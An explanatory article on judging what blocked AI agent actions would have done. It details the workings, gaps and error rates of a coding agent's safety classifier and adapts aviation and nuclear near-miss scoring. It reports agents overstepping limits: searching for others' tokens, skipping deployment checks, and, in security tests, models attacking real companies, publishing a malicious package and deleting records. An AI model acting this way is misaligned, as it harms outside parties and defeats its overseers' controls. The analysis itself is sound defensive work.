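# How to judge what a blocked AI agent action would have done

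## What is a blocked agent action, and why ask what it would have done?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes, such as shell commands, database queries, payments and messages. A blocked action is one that a person or a control stops before it takes effect. Since it had no effects to examine, an analyst has to reconstruct what it would have done from evidence in the systems around it.

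Suppose two agents each issue the command `dropdb customers`, which deletes a whole database in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. The command names a database but no server, so the program reads the server's address from a setting in the session. In one session, that setting leads to a test copy that a script built in the morning and will rebuild overnight. In the other, it leads to the database that holds a company's real customer records. A control blocks both commands, and the two log entries are identical. Without the control, the first command would have deleted the test copy, which nobody would have minded. The second might have deleted the customer database, a serious loss, or it might have failed, because PostgreSQL lets only a database's owner or an administrator delete it, and by default it will not delete a database that other clients are using. The text of the command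 is not enough to tell which of these outcomes would have followed.

The model in an agent produces only text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this shell command" or "fetch this web page". A surrounding program executes them and returns the output to the model as a tool result. If a system checks identity, the call also needs a credential, which can be a key, token, password or role that proves who is acting and with what rights. Agents often get their credentials from the machine they run on, so a programmer's agent may act with the programmer's access.

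A sandbox is an environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from live systems, the ones that real people, money or data depend on, but it can fail. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computers during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment, run by a third party, that let the models reach the internet.

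*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an activity log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, ideally kept separately for each component. When an action is blocked, the log normally contains the tool call and the refusal but no result.

### Where an action can stop

An action can stop at several points between the model's text and its effect. The model may refuse without making a tool call, which leaves an analyst hardly anything to reconstruct. A fixed rule may match the command's text and reject it. A person may deny it at a permission prompt. A classifier, here a second model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and refused, may reject it. If the call runs, a sandbox may block its network access, and the target system may apply its own permission check and reject the credential.

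A gate is any control that examines a proposed action and allows or refuses it. The stopping control is the gate that stopped the action, and the remaining controls are the gates the action would still have met had it not been stopped.

How much you can learn from a refusal depends on how far the action got. If a database server answers "permission denied", then the server exists, the agent could reach it, and the credential lacked that right. (There are exceptions, because some services return the same error for an object that does not exist and for one that the caller may not see.) If a person clicks "no" on the agent's own machine, the action stops before any of this is tested. The permission gates that vendors build into agents stop actions at that early point.

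### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a good example because the company has published much of how its gate works. It originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts and gradually stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, posted on 7 August 2026, announced it as the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The product documentation, *Permission modes*, now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

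A test reported in the August post helps explain the change. Researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product, but the gap is wide. In practice, a stop in a Claude Code log now tends to come from a classifier rather than a person.

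Each action goes through a fixed order, and the first step that applies decides:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which allow, refuse or force a prompt for particular commands. In auto mode it suspends allow rules so broad that they would permit arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command.
2. It lets through read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, apart from a list of protected paths and a prompt at the first read outside that directory.
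3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier. Deletions of critical directories, such as the user's home directory, follow a separate path.

The engineering post describes a classifier with two stages. The first is a fast pass that outputs a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through the case, and runs only if the first flags the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the fast pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the full pipeline let 17% through.

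At those rates, if a share *d* of all calls is dangerous, the classifier correctly blocks about 0.83*d* of all calls and mistakenly blocks about 0.004(1 − *d*). The two are equal when *d* is a little under 0.5%, so mistaken blocks outnumber justified ones if fewer than about one call in two hundred is dangerous. This threshold is rough because the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, but a block is clearly weak evidence that an action would have done damage.

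The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, in four groups. The first covers destruction and exfiltration (sending data out), such as overwriting a repository's history, mass-deleting cloud storage, or passing internal data to outsiders. The second covers weakening security, such as disabling logs, installing access keys that outlast the session, or editing the agent's own permissions. The third, "cross trust boundaries", includes running code from outside repositories and scanning credential stores for tokens that work. The fourth covers bypassing review or affecting other people, such as pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, or altering shared jobs the agent did not create.

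The classifier weighs both how dangerous an action is and whether the user asked for it. Anthropic's configuration reference distinguishes hard denies, which no user instruction can lift, from soft denies, which the user can clear by describing the exact action. The rule against data exfiltration is a hard deny by default. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed, and in most of them the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged the user's consent. The classifier can therefore block an action because nobody authorized it, even if the action would have had no effect.

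The engineering post illustrates the rules with cases adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. In each case, the action is blocked because of what it might do, and whether it would have done so depends on facts outside the command.

| What the agent did | Why auto mode would block it | What the outcome would have turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches", it listed the remote branches, matched a pattern and issued a delete | The request was vague, the deletion irreversible, and the user may have meant local branches only | Which branches matched, whether the account could delete them, who had copies |
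| After a login error, it searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | The tokens could belong to a different task | Whether it would have found any, and what they opened |
| Asked to "cancel my job", it chose the closest name on a computing cluster and tried to delete that job | The job could be someone else's | Whose job it was, and whether the cluster lets one user delete another's |
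| To share a script for debugging, it composed a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a site for code snippets | The user may consider the script confidential | What the script contained, and whether the machine had a working GitHub login |
| When a deployment failed a preliminary check, it retried with a flag that skips the check | The deployment could affect shared infrastructure | Whether the fault behind the failed check would have sunk the deployment anyway |

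### What the classifier receives, and what a denial leaves open

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because hostile text from web pages and files enters through them. Anthropic acknowledges that this limits what the classifier can check. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up.

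The classifier's input has grown since then. It now includes the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there is any such work to lose. Anthropic's August post adds a check on whether a code push would go to a public, private or trusted repository. For these operations, the verdict draws on a fact about the target. For others it generally does not, because in the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier still gets the commands and not their output, according to Anthropic's configuration reference.

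When the classifier lacks information about a target, it relies on names and defaults. Unless the operator lists specific sensitive systems, any host with "prod" in its name counts as one, so an abandoned machine called prod-old gets the same protection as the server that takes customers' orders. Any destination not listed as trusted counts as external, so auto mode may block an upload to the company's own storage as a leak. One default rule blocks a recursive forced delete whose target is a shell variable with no value assigned in the conversation, only because the classifier cannot determine what the command would delete. The block clears once the agent reissues the command with the literal path.

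A denial shows that the agent issued this exact command, and in most sessions it includes the name of the matched rule, such as "Production Deploy". It does not show that the target existed, that the credential worked, or that the command would have run. Claude Code also denies an action without a verdict if it cannot parse the classifier's answer, or if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request. It leaves these denials out of the list of recent denials, so an analyst who works from that list will miss them, and one who works from the full transcript has to avoid counting them as judgments of danger.

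An account of a blocked action can easily treat what the agent attempted as what would have happened. Anthropic's August post describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One was an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs), with queued deletions that "would have torn down" training jobs running on hundreds of processors. That may well be right, since Anthropic can inspect its own cluster. But the post does not establish whether the session's credential had rights over those jobs, or whether any remaining control would have blocked the deletions.

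The session continues after a denial. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. For runs with no user present, the engineering post said that Claude Code terminates the process at that limit. This has since changed, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. A classifier that Anthropic built in August 2026 for its own high-risk tests is stricter. It blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human. In the ordinary product, the log after a block may therefore contain further attempts at the same goal, which are also evidence.

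### Who needs the answer, and what it consists of

Ezell and colleagues write for incident investigators, and their list of what developers should retain is close to what someone would need to reconstruct what a blocked action would have done: the actions an agent attempted with a tool, how it gained access, the tool's state before, during and after, and any errors. Operators, the people and companies that run agents, have a more immediate need for that reconstruction, so they can decide whether to relax a rule that keeps stopping harmless work or withdraw a credential that would have let a harmful command through. An insurer would want to know whether the block protected a test copy or a customer database.

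Regulators need to ask this question to apply the definitions they use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, distinguishes incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI hazard as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Deciding whether a blocked command meets that definition requires some view of what the command would have affected.

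That view depends partly on whether one asks for the worst outcome or the most credible one. Under either standard the analyst has four facts to establish:

- Target: which system the action would have reached, and who depended on it. For `dropdb customers`, this is the server address in the session's settings.
- Credential: what the key, token or role behind the action could really do there, as against what its owner issued it for. Here, whether the account owned the database.
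- Execution: whether the command would have run, or would have failed on an error or a remaining control. Other clients connected to the database would have been enough to defeat this one.
- Reversibility: whether anyone could have restored the earlier state, and how much would have stayed lost. For a deleted database that comes down to the last backup, its age, and whether it actually restores.

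## Which possible outcome counts as the credible one?

Even with those four facts, an analyst usually has several possible outcomes left and has to decide which one to report. Suppose the blocked command was again `dropdb customers`, aimed at a live database with records on 40,000 customers. The analyst estimates a 70% chance that the server would have refused because other clients were using the database. There is a 25% chance that the deletion would have succeeded and staff would have restored last night's backup, losing the 2,000 records that had changed since then. In the remaining 5%, the backup would have failed to restore and the company would have lost all 40,000 records. These figures are made up, and real estimates would be much rougher.

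The same evidence supports four different answers:

| Candidate | What it means | For this command |
|---|---|---|
| Worst conceivable | The gravest outcome that nobody can rule out | All 40,000 records and every other copy are gone, and the company closes |
| Worst credible | The gravest outcome for which each step has some support in the evidence | All 40,000 records are gone |
| Most credible | The likeliest single outcome | The server refuses and nothing is lost |
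| Expected | The average over all outcomes, weighted by probability | 2,500 records (0.25 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 40,000) |

Judging a blocked action by its worst conceivable outcome doesn't help an operator decide which blocks to investigate, because that outcome is nearly the same for every command that touches a database. It also sets no limit on which consequences to include. An analyst who assumes that every copy of the data is lost could also assume lawsuits. Its advantages are that it requires no investigation and nobody can accuse the analyst of playing the event down.

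The worst credible outcome excludes outcomes that are merely conceivable. In the example, total loss is credible if nobody has tried to restore a backup for a year, but only conceivable if a test restore worked last week. The worst credible outcome is the one to use when deciding what access an agent should have, because a credential that can destroy 40,000 records is a problem even if that loss is unlikely. However, two careful analysts can disagree about which outcomes are credible, and the answer may change completely depending on who is right.

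The most credible outcome is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "what would have happened". An analyst can also check it directly, in this example by finding out whether other clients were using the database. But it leaves out every other outcome. In the example, the most likely answer is "nothing would have happened", which omits a 30% chance of losing data.

An expected value accounts for every branch, which suits an insurer covering thousands of similar commands. But an analyst looking at one command rarely has the probabilities it requires, and the result is sensitive to the least certain of them. Four-fifths of the 2,500 comes from the 5% branch. If the analyst had put that branch at 1% and moved the other four points to the refusal, the figure would have been 900. The expected value also doesn't describe a possible outcome, since the company doesn't lose 2,500 records in any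 of the three branches.

The credible outcome of a blocked action is the result it would realistically have had, so the analyst should lead with the most credible candidate. When the worst credible outcome differs in kind from that one, as it does here, the analyst should also report it as the upper end of a range.

### Scoring how close an event came

Safety staff in older industries have the same difficulty with near misses. Smith (2018), in *Event Risk Scoring*, an article for the risk consultancy DNV, compares two broad ways of scoring them. In one, the analyst scores the risk that the event will happen again. No event recurs with exactly the same equipment, people and conditions, so the analyst is scoring the risk of similar events and has to decide what counts as similar. In the other, the analyst imagines the event escalating into an accident and scores how close it came to becoming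 one.

The closeness approach is the right one for judging a blocked action. How often agents issue deletion commands has no bearing on what this particular command would have done, though that frequency is worth knowing.

Smith concedes that re-imagining an event is subjective and that different people will score it differently. DNV analysed 26 scoring methods from rail, aviation, nuclear, healthcare and other industries for a British rail safety body, then developed its own along these lines. Prospective users tried it in a workshop, and DNV changed it to reduce the variation between their scores. An operator who wants consistent answers about blocked actions will probably need to test and revise the scoring method in the same way.

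### ARMS Event Risk Classification

Aviation has two methods based on closeness. The older comes from ARMS (Aviation Risk Management Solutions), a working group of safety practitioners that started in 2007. Nisula (2008), in *Operational Risk Management*, presented the group's work with an invented example. An airliner with 110 passengers almost overruns the end of the runway because a maintenance error has weakened its brakes. The actual outcome is a few blown tyres. The most likely accident would have been an overrun with some injuries and few or no deaths. In the worst case, everyone on board would have died. An analyst rating the "severity" of this event could mean any of these three outcomes, or could imagine a worse one with a bigger aircraft or a more dangerous airport.

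The group's answer, Event Risk Classification (ERC), consists of two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible accident outcome have been? And how effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident? A barrier is any measure that prevents an accident or limits the damage. (Nisula's slides had "most probable" where later versions have "most credible".)

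*ARMS-Event Risk Classification* (Chakib, 2022) describes four grades for the second question. Barriers are "effective" if there was a good safety margin, typically from several sound barriers. They are "limited" if the situation was abnormal but a considerable margin remained, and "minimal" if some barriers still stood but together did little. They are "not effective" if the accident happened, or if only luck or exceptional skill prevented it. The analyst ignores barriers that had already failed.

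The two answers give a score, with these values in Nisula's version:

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| One or two deaths, several serious injuries, major damage | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No damage or injury possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

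Among the three rows where harm is possible, each step up in severity multiplies the score by five. If the remaining barriers at the runway were minimal, the blown tyres would score 20, an overrun with one or two deaths 100, and an overrun that killed everyone 500. The choice of outcome therefore affects the score as much as any finding about the brakes.

The first question begins "if the event had escalated into an accident", so its answer is never "nothing" unless no accident was possible. For `dropdb customers`, the most credible *accident* is the loss of 2,000 records, which has a 25% probability, out of a 30% probability of losing any data. The most credible outcome overall is that the server refuses the command, but the refusal comes in only at the second question, as something that stood between the command and the loss. An analyst who answers only the first question has described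 how bad the action could plausibly have been, but hasn't shown that it would have done any harm.

Chakib adds that the answer has to be the accident itself, not an intermediate point. By the same reasoning, the outcome of a blocked command is what the customers and the company would have lost, not that the command would have run.

ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) is guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. It notes that asking for the most credible outcome is "subtly different" from asking for the worst outcome, which is what people usually rate on a conventional risk matrix. ICAO recommends the method for aviation as simple and practical, and lists several limits:

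- Its designers intended it for aviation and did not envisage its use in any other industry.
- Nobody has reviewed the process since 2010, and it has no current custodian, because the working group no longer meets.
- An organisation needs a barrier model suited to its own work before it can use the method.
- It assumes that accidents unfold along a line, one step after another.

The first of these rules out borrowing the scores, which the working group developed from data on accident losses. The two questions can still be borrowed, because they make sense for databases as well as runways. For an agent, the barrier model would be an ordered list of the gates an action has to pass. The linear assumption is the hardest of the four to apply to agents, since an agent that is refused once may well try another route.

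### The European Risk Classification Scheme

The European Commission developed a second method, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), with the member states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and set it out in Regulation (EU) 2020/2034. In a later regulation, the Commission asked national authorities to make sure that the classifications in their occurrence reports follow the scheme.

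EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (ERCS) describes how an analyst rates the "worst likely accident outcome", using different standards for the accident's type and size. The type is the most likely accident that the event could have escalated to, such as a runway excursion or a collision with terrain. The size depends mainly on how many people the aircraft could carry and whether it was near a populated area. A table combines the two into a severity letter, from A (no likelihood of an accident) through E, I, M and S to X (potentially more than 100 deaths).

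The two methods disagree on Nisula's landing. An ERC analyst would pick an overrun with few deaths. ERCS would rate the event S, for 20 to 100 possible deaths, because the aircraft had 110 passengers and S is the highest severity available for a runway excursion. The ERCS answer is further from what would probably have happened, but two analysts are more likely to agree on it because they can look up the number of seats. For a blocked command, the ERCS approach would take the type of harm from what the command does and the size from what the target holds, so any successful `dropdb customers` would count as the loss of 40,000 records. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it overstates the harm whenever a backup would have worked.

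The closeness part of the score comes from eight barriers in a fixed order, each with a weight: the design of aircraft and equipment (5), planning (2), regulations and procedures (3), the awareness and actions of the people involved (2), warning systems (3), late recovery (1), protections that reduce the damage (1), and the low energy of the event (1), which applies only to types such as ground damage. The analyst gives each barrier one of six labels:

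- *Stopped*: the barrier prevented the accident.
- *Remaining known*: the analyst knows that the barrier still stood between the event and the accident.
- *Remaining assumed*: the analyst assumes so.
- *Failed known*: the analyst knows that the barrier failed.
- *Failed assumed*: the analyst assumes so, with little or no information.
- *Not applicable*: the barrier has nothing to do with this event.

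Suppose a small airliner with up to 19 seats descends towards a hillside in cloud, the terrain warning sounds, and the crew climb away. The score works out as follows.

1. A collision with terrain and between 2 and 19 possible deaths give severity M.
2. The warning system stopped the event, so its weight of 3 counts.
3. Late recovery and protections come after the warning and remained, which adds 1 and 1. The low-energy barrier does not apply.
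4. The sum is 5, which the scheme converts to a barrier score of 3.
5. The result is M3. Its numerical value is 100, and it falls in the yellow band for elevated risk.

The four barriers before the warning have a combined weight of 12. The analyst leaves them out because the aircraft was already heading for the hillside despite them. If the analyst mistook the order of the barriers and counted these four as remaining, the sum would be 17 and the grade M9, with a value of 0.0001, which is a millionth of the correct value.

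The scheme needs two changes for blocked actions. The first is to leave out the points for the barrier that stopped the event. Counting them is reasonable when measuring how close a flight came to disaster, because a warning that worked is part of the safety margin. But an analyst who wants to know what would have happened without the warning has to subtract its 3 points. The sum then drops to 2, the grade becomes M1, and the value rises from 100 to 10,000, which is in the red band. Judging a blocked action likewise means asking what would have happened without the block.

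The other concerns the labels. The analyst records whether a barrier's status is known or assumed, but this does not affect the score, because "remaining assumed" counts as much as "remaining known". If both late barriers on the hillside were only assumed to remain, and had in fact failed, the correct value would be 1,000 instead of 100. This approach is defensible for sorting large numbers of reports that often lack detail. For a single blocked command, the analyst can often find out a barrier's actual status in a few minutes, for example by checking which rights the database gives the agent's account.

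### Which controls stay in place

When you imagine a blocked action going through, you have to decide which other controls to remove besides the gate that stopped it. You could remove no others, every control that exists because of AI agents (classifiers, permission prompts, agent sandboxes), or all controls. Three commands, each blocked by a classifier, show how much this choice matters.

| Blocked command | Only the stopping control removed | All controls added for AI agents removed | All controls removed |
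|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the orders table, using a role that can only read | The database denies it | The database denies it | The table is gone |
| Upload a customer file from a sandbox with no outbound network access | The sandbox blocks it | The file leaves the company | The file leaves the company |
| Delete the customer database as its owner, with no other clients using it | The database is gone | The database is gone | The database is gone |

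The first command is the clearest case for imagining the system without only the control that stopped the action. The classifier was right to be suspicious, but the database would have denied the command anyway, so the credible outcome is an error message. The agent would not have deleted the orders table in the system as it stood. By the same rule, the deletions on Anthropic's cluster "would have torn down" its training jobs only if the cluster would have accepted them.

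Removing one control also changes the least about the world, and the remaining conditions can be checked, such as the database's permissions, the sandbox's settings and the server's address at the moment of the block. The ERCS rule about order applies here too, so controls that the action had already passed get no credit, and controls that it would still have met stay in place.

There are two objections to this rule. First, it can make good controls look useless. Suppose the classifier and the sandbox each catch every upload of customer files. If you imagine removing either one, the other still catches the upload, so the credible outcome is "nothing". An operator could conclude that neither is needed, switch off both, and lose the files. The reconstruction is correct for each action, but it's a poor guide to how useful a control is. To find that out, the operator would have to work through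 the same uploads with both controls removed.

Second, the analyst may count on a control that would not have worked. The ERCS labels help prevent this. In the first row of the table, the database's permission check is "remaining known" if somebody has read the role's rights, and "remaining assumed" if the only evidence is that the role's name is `reports_readonly`. A reasonable policy is to let only known controls turn a harmful outcome into a harmless one, and to treat assumed controls as a source of uncertainty. This will sometimes overstate the harm, but it also gives the analyst a reason to check the assumed controls.

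The case for ignoring every control added for AI agents is that it allows comparisons. Otherwise, the same attempt by the same agent looks harmless at a company with a strict sandbox and dangerous at one without. A researcher comparing two models across many companies would want to remove that difference, and so might an operator deciding how much its agent-specific safeguards contribute.

But it is hard to say which controls belong on the list. If an administrator created the read-only role specifically for the reporting agent, it is arguably a control added for AI agents, and the outcome in the first row changes from a denial to a lost database table. If the company runs all untrusted code in the same sandbox, whether a person or an agent wrote it, the sandbox arguably isn't a control added for AI agents, and the second row changes too. The imagined world may also be unrealistic, because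 a company without these controls might never have given an agent access to its customer files.

Assuming that no controls exist can put an upper limit on the harm, and it requires no survey of defences. But it doesn't give a credible outcome, because passwords and permissions are controls too. Without them, any command could reach any system, so an agent that mistyped a server's name could have deleted anything in the company.

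Sometimes luck, rather than a control, would have stopped an action. Other clients happened to be using the customer database, and an hour later there might have been none. Aviation's two methods treat luck differently. ERC gives the lowest barrier grade to an event that only luck kept from being an accident, while ERCS includes "providence" in its "protections" barrier, which carries a weight of 1. For a blocked action, the reconstruction should include the other clients because they would have made the command fail, but the analyst should record them as luck because nobody can rely on them next time.

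### The ceiling and the layers in the nuclear scale

Nuclear regulators use the case with all controls removed, but only as an upper limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) includes rules for rating events without actual consequences on a scale from 0 to 7. For facilities other than working power reactors, the rater starts with the accidents that would have been physically possible "had all the safety provisions related to the event been deficient". The words "related to the event" mean the rater does not assume that every defence on the site failed.

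The worst such accident sets a ceiling on the event's rating. The ceiling is Level 3 if the accident could reach Levels 5 to 7, Level 2 if it could reach only Level 3 or 4, and Level 1 if it could reach no more than Level 2. The rater then counts the independent safety layers that remained. Under a Level 3 ceiling, the event is rated Level 0 if more than three layers remained, Level 1 if three did, Level 2 if two did, and Level 3 if one or none did.

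The IAEA also has a procedure for faults found in time, which closely resembles reconstructing a blocked action. The rater assumes that the faulty part had failed, rates that imagined failure, and then lowers the rating according to how likely the failure was. In one worked example, staff at a power reactor find a very small leak in a safety injection line, a pipe that feeds cooling water to the reactor in an emergency. If the pipe had broken, the reactor would have lost a large amount of coolant while all its safety systems still worked, which is rated Level 2. The rating drops to Level 1 because the pipe only leaked. But the other injection lines had similar defects, so a single cause could have broken all of them, and the rating goes back up to Level 2.

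However, the final rating can't be used to judge what would have happened, because the scale measures how far the defences had worn down. Under INES, an event gets a basic rating of 0 if the designers expected that sort of challenge and the systems meant for it were fully available and worked as they should. By that standard, a classifier that correctly blocks the deletion of a customer database would get a 0, however much data was at stake. The IAEA also excludes security events and malicious acts from the scale.

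The way of counting layers does transfer. Two warning signals that go through one interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe operation) count as one layer. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two, unless they depend on the same support system. In another of the IAEA's examples, a voltage surge disabled two of a reactor's four backup power units. Investigators found that the surge could easily have disabled all four, and the rating went up by one level.

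An analyst should check that the remaining controls work independently before counting them as separate layers. A classifier and a sandbox amount to one layer if a single settings file can switch off both and the agent can edit that file. This matters most when the blocked action is an edit to that file that would have switched them off. The analyst then can't use either control to show that the agent's next command would have failed.

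## Was the action aimed at a live system or a sandbox?

An analyst needs to know which system an action was aimed at to list the controls the action would still have met. People usually tell a test system from a live one by its name, but names are weak evidence. Anyone can name a server `staging`, and the name stays the same if someone later connects a real service to it.

### Tracing a name to its target

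Checking an identifier that users can't edit is safer than relying on a name. In Google Cloud, for instance, the owner of a project (a container for a customer's cloud resources) can change its display name at any time, but the project's ID stays fixed. Five kinds of evidence are useful, but each can mislead on its own.

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account or project identifier | Whose resources the command would have acted on | Some companies keep test and live systems in one account |
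| Resolved network address | Which machine the name led to | Many private networks use the same addresses, and a local address may forward elsewhere |
| Connection string (the text that gives a program its server, database and user) | Where the program would have connected | An option in the command can override it |
| Resource ID | Which disk, storage bucket or database the command named | It doesn't show which applications depend on that resource |
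| Key type, test or live | Whether the provider would have treated the request as real | It doesn't cover what the company's own software does next |

The command `dropdb customers` names no server, so the analyst starts with the session's settings, such as the environment variable `PGHOST`. The analyst then has to look up the server's address from the machine the agent was using, because a company's internal name service can give a different answer from the public one. If the address is that of the machine itself, the analyst also has to check for port forwarding. Developers often forward a local port to a remote database, so a command aimed at "localhost" can delete production data.

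The analyst can confirm the result by checking the server's system identifier, a number that PostgreSQL generates when it sets up a server's files. The analyst also needs the server's address, because a test server built from a disk image of production keeps production's identifier.

Evidence about the target has to describe it as it was when the action was blocked. A transcript usually contains the command but not the session's environment variables, and an administrator may have since pointed the server's name at another machine. Change records for the name service and a saved copy of the session's settings are better evidence than looking up the name a week later.

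Payment providers make the distinction easier to check by building it into the credential. Stripe, a large payment company, issues secret keys that begin with `sk_test_` or `sk_live_`, according to its developer documentation. A request to charge a card with a test key creates a record that looks like a payment, but Stripe doesn't pass it to the card networks and no money moves. The same request with a live key charges a real card. Stripe also keeps test and live records separate, so a test key can't refund a live payment even if the agent supplies the payment's exact identifier. Each payment record has a `livemode` field, which is true for live payments and false for test ones.

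If a gate stops a refund, the first eight characters of the Stripe key show whether a customer could have received money, even if the agent's script is named `refund_test.py`. Many tools hide secrets, so the log may show only a variable such as `$STRIPE_KEY`. Someone with access to the company's secret store then has to look up how the key begins. If the key is live, the account still needs to be checked, because an account that has never taken a payment has nothing to refund.

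### Test systems with live parts

Many environments are partly test and partly live, so a single label will be wrong for some actions. The analyst has to determine whether the particular deletion, upload or message would have reached a live system.

Suppose a company's staging site, a copy of the live service where staff test changes, has its own database but shares a storage bucket with production, which keeps customers' uploaded documents there. If an agent's commands to empty the staging database and clear out "old uploads" were blocked in the same session, the first would have affected only test rows, but the second would have affected customers' documents. Comparing the bucket IDs in the staging and production configuration files would reveal the overlap. If staging keeps its files in a separate folder of the shared bucket, deleting that folder would be harmless, but deleting the whole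 bucket would also delete customers' documents.

Anthropic's post on auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is an honest mistake about how far the action extends, such as thinking that a shared resource belongs to a test, and Anthropic's engineers have seen this problem in their own staff's sessions. The agent at the software company PocketOS likewise guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

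When a test copy holds real customers' data, the harm a blocked action would have done depends on whether it would have destroyed the data or disclosed it. Deleting the copy would leave the original intact, and someone would spend a morning rebuilding the copy. Uploading it to an outside site would expose the customers as much as uploading the production file would. European data protection law covers personal data wherever a company keeps it, including in test copies.

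The analyst should look at the rows themselves. The company may have masked the names and addresses, but masking scripts can miss a free-text column where staff typed phone numbers. A copy made in March exposes the people who were customers then. The copy may also contain access tokens that live systems still accept, in which case the blocked read could have given the agent access to those systems.

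A sandbox with open internet access protects the operator's machines and does much less for everyone else's. Deleting files inside it is harmless. But a stopped request to an outside address could have reached any public service that accepts requests from strangers, and any service for which the sandbox held a working credential. Many sandboxes permit connections only to a short list of sites, typically the registries from which agents install software. The analyst then has to find out whether those sites also accept uploads, because an agent that can publish a package there can reach everyone who installs it. (If the network is fully closed, that is a reason why the command would have failed.)

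Some test systems can send messages to real people. A staging version of an online shop may hold a copy of the real customer list and use the company's real mail server. A blocked command to "remind all overdue customers" would then have sent real customers emails that nobody could take back. To check, the analyst needs the addresses in the list and the mail settings, which may divert every message to one internal mailbox.

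Events (automatic notices that one program sends to another) cause the same problem less visibly. When a payment succeeds, Stripe can notify the company's software, which might then tell a warehouse to ship the goods. Stripe warns that platforms taking payments for other sellers can receive test events alongside live ones at their production address, and it recommends checking the `livemode` field. If the warehouse software skips that check, a payment made with a test key will ship a real parcel even though no money has moved.

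### What the agent and the operator believed

An analyst can usually find an opinion about whether the target was live or a sandbox in the prompt, the agent's reasoning or the operator's account. A series of failed security tests in 2026 shows that these opinions deserve little weight.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the details of the unauthorized access that the company disclosed that summer. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the machines were online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had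 entered the systems of a real organisation, three organisations in all:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter more of its infrastructure.
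- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application.

The operators thought none of this was possible. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but continued anyway, reasoning in two of the runs that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for websites' identities) and partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. Neither observation shows which system the model was acting on. The research model eventually noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. An analyst would also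 have looked for an account identifier.

Anthropic's July post attributed the attacks to the models' false belief that the targets were simulated. Anthropic later wrote, in a longer assessment, that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run without the preceding conversation, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Analysts can make the same mistake, so they should read the tool results before the agent's explanations.

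The operator's knowledge was incomplete in other ways too. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It later found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. For the Opus 4.7 case, the July post mentions several hundred rows, and the later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

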